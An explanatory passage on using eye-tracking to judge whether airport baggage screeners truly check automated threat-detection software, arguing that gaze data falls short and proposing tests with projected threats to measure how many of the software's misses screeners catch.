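A gaze record can show roughly which parts of an image a screener looked at, so it can reveal when their oversight of the software is only nominal. If a screener searches widely without the software but fixates almost entirely inside its frames when using it, that is strong evidence that they no longer check the whole bag. One unfixated corner in one bag is much weaker evidence, because people can identify some objects in peripheral vision.

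Evidence that a screener looked over the whole image is weaker still. A screener can look straight at a bomb without recognising it, or search the whole bag and then accept the software's verdict. In the British breast-screening study, readers' eye movements were almost the same with the software as without it, but readers using it detected far fewer of the cancers it missed. A regulator who saw only those eye movements might have concluded that oversight was working well. If an airport required screeners to look at a minimum share of each image, they could also learn to sweep their eyes across it just to meet the requirement.

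Gaze data also cannot show whether the screener has any power over the outcome. ICAO advises airports to make clear which decisions the machine makes and which the person makes. Under automatic referral, a screener can send more bags to secondary screening but cannot clear a bag the software has marked. If software clears an unmarked bag before anyone sees it, there is no human decision to oversee.

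To find out whether a screener is a real second check, an airport has to measure how many of the software's misses the screener catches. It could project threats onto bag images, leaving some images unmarked and marking the wrong item in others, and compare the results with those of screeners who view similar images without the software. Detecting a rise in misses from 20 to 30 per cent would take roughly 290 projected threats in each condition, or more if a few screeners saw most of them. That is feasible, since the European airport studied by Buser and colleagues averaged about 800 projected threats a day. Recording gaze during the test would help show whether the extra misses were scanning errors or recognition errors.
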